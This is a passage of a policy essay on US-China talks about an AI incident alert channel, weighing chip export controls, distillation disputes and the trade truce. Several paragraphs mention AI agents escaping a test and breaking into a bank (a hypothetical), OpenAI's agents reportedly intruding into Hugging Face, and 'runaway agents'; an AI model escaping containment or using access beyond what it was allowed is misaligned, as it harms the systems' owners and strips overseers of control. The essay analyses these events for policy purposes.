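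The dispute over chips may still be why a separate session on AI safety apparently never took place around the Shenzhen summit. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told CNA that the chance of such talks had probably narrowed. She attributed this to a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, and to the fight it exposed inside the Trump administration, which left Chinese officials unsure whom they could talk to. Chip policy can therefore delay the talks even if Chinese officials set no conditions.

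The talks are harder because the same American department handles both AI diplomacy and chip restrictions. The Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue, wrote the November rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint. He Lifeng therefore has to discuss an alert channel with a man whose staff have just made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips. American officials have also brought commercial rivalry into the AI talks by putting distillation on their list of subjects. The record since May suggests that both governments will raise these disputes, but that neither has so far made them a condition for talking about attacks.

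### Tools that catch attackers and enforce export controls

An investigator trying to find the person behind an AI agent needs much the same records as an official looking for smuggled chips. The table compares three tools that could come up in the talks.

| Tool | Use against attackers | Use against China's access to American technology |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks at data centres | Find out who paid for the chips that ran the attack | Find Chinese companies that rent many chips |
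| Chip location checks | Find out roughly where the machine is | Detect chips that somebody has moved to China |
| Developers' account data | Find out who instructed the agent | Detect Chinese companies that use or copy American models under false names |

The November rule relies on customer checks. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that chip suppliers should keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether those customers have Chinese owners. If the data centre won't provide the information, the law treats the supplier as if it knew the chips were going to a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The checks also cover customers who use the chips to train or run models for somebody else.

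These records would sometimes help to catch an attacker who runs an open-weight model on rented chips, where the developer cannot see the activity. But the rule is designed to find large Chinese companies, and attackers are usually small. A criminal group can run a capable open-weight model on a few dozen chips or fewer, far below the threshold of about 750. It may also pay with a stolen card, or break into the account of an honest customer whose ownership would pass the check. Security staff would want to see payments, logins and sudden changes in use, which matter much less to an export official. Checking ownership and watching for attacks overlap, but a data centre could do either one without the other.

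A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a fast answer proves that the chip is near the server. A chip in Kuala Lumpur could answer a server in Singapore within 4 or 5 milliseconds, while one in Shenzhen would need at least 25. The check helps against smuggling but does little to stop an attack, because an attacker can rent a chip or hijack an account without moving the chip.

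China has already objected to location checks. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, contained a backdoor, after American lawmakers proposed compulsory location tracking. Nvidia denied it. If American negotiators left location checks out of the talks, they would give up very little protection against attackers and would remove one of the strongest reasons to suspect that the talks are about chips.

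Account data is the most useful of the three for both purposes. Signs of a spy group, such as many accounts with the same instructions or payment through a relay service, may equally be signs of a Chinese company evading Anthropic's ban. A Chinese developer might therefore refuse even a reasonable request. If OpenAI asked DeepSeek about twenty suspicious accounts, DeepSeek could wonder whether OpenAI wanted help catching criminals or identifying DeepSeek's own business partners.

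Honest incident reports could cause the same trouble. Suppose a Chinese developer's agents escape from a test and break into an American bank, and the developer sends the bank the network addresses the agents used. One of the addresses belongs to a data centre in Malaysia, where the developer rents 2,000 Nvidia chips through a company that has no licence. An export official who saw the report could use it to open a case. Knowing this, the developer's lawyers might advise it to send nothing.

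The simplest remedy is a promise that neither government will use a warning or incident report to enforce export controls. Australia has similar limited use rules for companies that report a cyber attack. The promise would be hard to verify, because an official who learned of the data centre from the report could later say that he had found it another way. The governments could lower this risk by choosing who receives the reports. The American testing centre for AI models would be an obvious recipient, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip rules. CISA does not enforce them. The developer could also report directly to the bank, which needs the addresses to secure its systems and has no reason to care who rented the chips.

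The third premise is therefore largely right about the tools, but it applies mainly when one side wants to look through the other's records. These problems don't arise when one country warns the other about a gang that uses neither country's rented chips.

### Distillation and distrust

Developers routinely distil their own models by training smaller, cheaper ones on the larger ones' answers. American developers forbid outsiders from distilling their models to build competing products. American officials also worry that distillation weakens their chip rules, because a company with fewer chips can copy abilities that would have taken it longer to develop alone.

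The American accusations grew harsher during 2026. According to The Times, a White House memo in April accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, but did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing them. The three US agencies' advisory of 8 September suggested that Beijing probably knew about such campaigns. It named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. China rejected the advisory. Twelve days after it was issued, Bessent and He discussed the alert channel in New York.

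The advisory is awkward for any exchange between developers because it names the companies that would have to take part on the Chinese side. Sharing detection methods also carries a practical risk. Distillers, like spies and criminals, spread their questions over many accounts to avoid notice, so a description of how Anthropic finds coordinated accounts could help DeepSeek distil Claude as well as find hackers. This is a good reason to keep detection methods secret, but not to withhold a warning that a gang is attacking banks, which would be of no use to somebody training a model.

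The June order that briefly cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two strongest models gave Chinese officials their own evidence that American commitments are fragile. If Washington can cut off even security specialists in allied countries, a Chinese developer has little reason to make its defences depend on continued help from an American one. Such reversals do less damage to an exchange of warnings, because warnings already received remain useful.

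Both leaders' circles also suspect that safety is a pretext. Sullivan described the Chinese fear of an American trap. Trump voiced the reverse suspicion after the September summit, telling reporters that the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading". Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel*, an Associated Press report, quotes him as adding that he would "rather not integrate" because the United States was at least a year ahead. Such suspicion would probably block a joint limit on training new models, which would hold back the leader more than the follower. It is a weaker objection to sharing warnings, because that does not slow anyone's research.

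### An American lead as a defence

On 20 November, Bessent offered an alternative to cooperation. He told CNBC that American developers had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in attacks, The Straits Times reported.

This argument has some merit. The side with the stronger model can find and fix flaws in its own software before an attacker has a comparable model. Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos for this purpose. Hackers who use DeepSeek because it is cheap and refuses few requests would do more damage if it were as capable as the best American models.

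But a lead does not prevent attacks by American models, such as the Hugging Face intrusion. The country with the most capable models is also the most likely to lose control of a dangerous one. Finding a flaw first is of limited help to a hospital that takes months to install the patch. The lead may also be short. Trump estimated it at a year or more, perhaps two, while CSIS wrote in May that it could be measured in "mere months".

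Chinese officials take such statements as proof that the United States wants to hold China back. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" that suppresses China's technology industries, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The complaint is partly fair, because American officials openly say they want to stay ahead and the rule applies to data centres in countries that have no dispute with China. China also put pressure on American industry with its ban on mineral exports to the United States, which is now suspended.

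Da Wei of Tsinghua University wrote in September that China now sees itself as an equal and is less afraid that containment will stop its development, according to TNW. He expects this confidence to make Beijing more restrained. TNW pointed out that it could also make Beijing less interested in American proposals, because a government that thinks it is winning has less reason to make concessions for a monitoring agreement it never asked for.

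Bessent's argument and the case for warnings don't conflict. The United States could keep its chip controls, try to stay ahead, and still warn Beijing when an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's systems.

### Keeping the two subjects apart

Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua researcher, suggested in May that the governments leave chips to other meetings, which he thought could improve the atmosphere of the AI talks, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Duty officers could then test the alert line while other officials argued about chips.

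Chips are so far off the agenda of the AI talks, but the talks are part of the trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as a first AI dialogue "under" the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. If Beijing broke off trade talks over a new chip rule, the AI dialogue would have no other forum. In a similar case in 2014, China suspended a joint working group on cyber security after the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking.

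Chips could arguably serve as an incentive for cooperation instead. China wants access to advanced computing power, and the United States wants Chinese developers to report misuse, so Washington could offer licences to data centres whose Chinese customers agree to report incidents. Miller recalls that some analysts had pointed out that renting chips to Chinese companies could give the United States leverage if China came to depend on the chips. Such a trade might produce more reports than an appeal to shared danger.

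Tying chip licences to incident reports would make the reports less reliable. A Chinese developer that reported incidents to keep its licence would have a reason to send many trivial ones and to hide any that might lead to its loss. Every dispute about chips would also threaten the warnings. The American side would face objections in Congress, where members of both parties want stricter controls. It seems better to keep warnings that help both countries separate from chip negotiations. A bargain over chips might be worth trying for something that China would otherwise never provide, such as outside testing of its strongest models.

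The two governments could write into the agreement that neither will suspend the alert line because of a dispute about trade or technology. Either government could still break that promise, but the line would be easier to protect if cyber security officials ran it, since they would not be involved in trade talks.

### The truce, the minerals and the progress of 2026

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that the progress of 2026 had little to do with AI risk. Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a tacit bargain behind the truce, in which Washington held back new technology restrictions and China let critical minerals flow to the United States. On this view, the AI dialogue was an easy way to fill a list of summit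 results, and Beijing kept chips out of it to protect the truce.

China's minerals affect its relations with the United States. China produces 99 per cent of the world's low-purity gallium, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and within weeks China responded with broad controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Both sides later shelved these measures.

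Triolo had predicted in September that Beijing would treat any new control as a breach of the truce and retaliate strongly, but the Chinese response in November 2026 was much milder. Eight days after the new chip rule, the commerce ministry extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports until 27 January. Chinese officials may have accepted the American claim that the rule only closed a loophole, or they may be planning to respond later. Either way, they evidently valued the truce more than an immediate reply. The sceptic's explanation fits this well, and it also explains why the leaders could meet so calmly on the day the rule took effect.

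The truce explains the timing of the AI talks less well. It had been in place for about half a year before the Trump administration showed much interest in them. The Times attributes the change of mind to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, which became public in April 2026. More than a year earlier, Sullivan had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but it "didn't seem particularly interested". By September, when Bessent proposed the alert channel, OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face. The subjects of the talks closely match these events. If the talks were only meant to make a trade deal look better, the two governments could have chosen a vaguer subject than incident warnings.

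The most likely explanation combines the two. New models and runaway agents gave the governments something to discuss, and the truce gave them regular meetings and a reason to avoid a quarrel over chips. It also helped that they gave up almost nothing by agreeing to a written plan for an alert channel and a spoken understanding about military decisions. The progress is therefore little evidence of whether either government would make real sacrifices to cooperate.

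The tariff truce expires on 10 January, and on 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20 per cent on China, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The US Senate's defence bill contains the MATCH Act, which would press allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that Beijing would probably regard such restrictions as "a pretty big red line". If the truce collapses, the alert channel will face a harder test. If officials keep building it anyway, fear of AI-directed attacks was probably a strong motive in its own right, but if Beijing drops it, the sceptics will have been mostly right about 2026.
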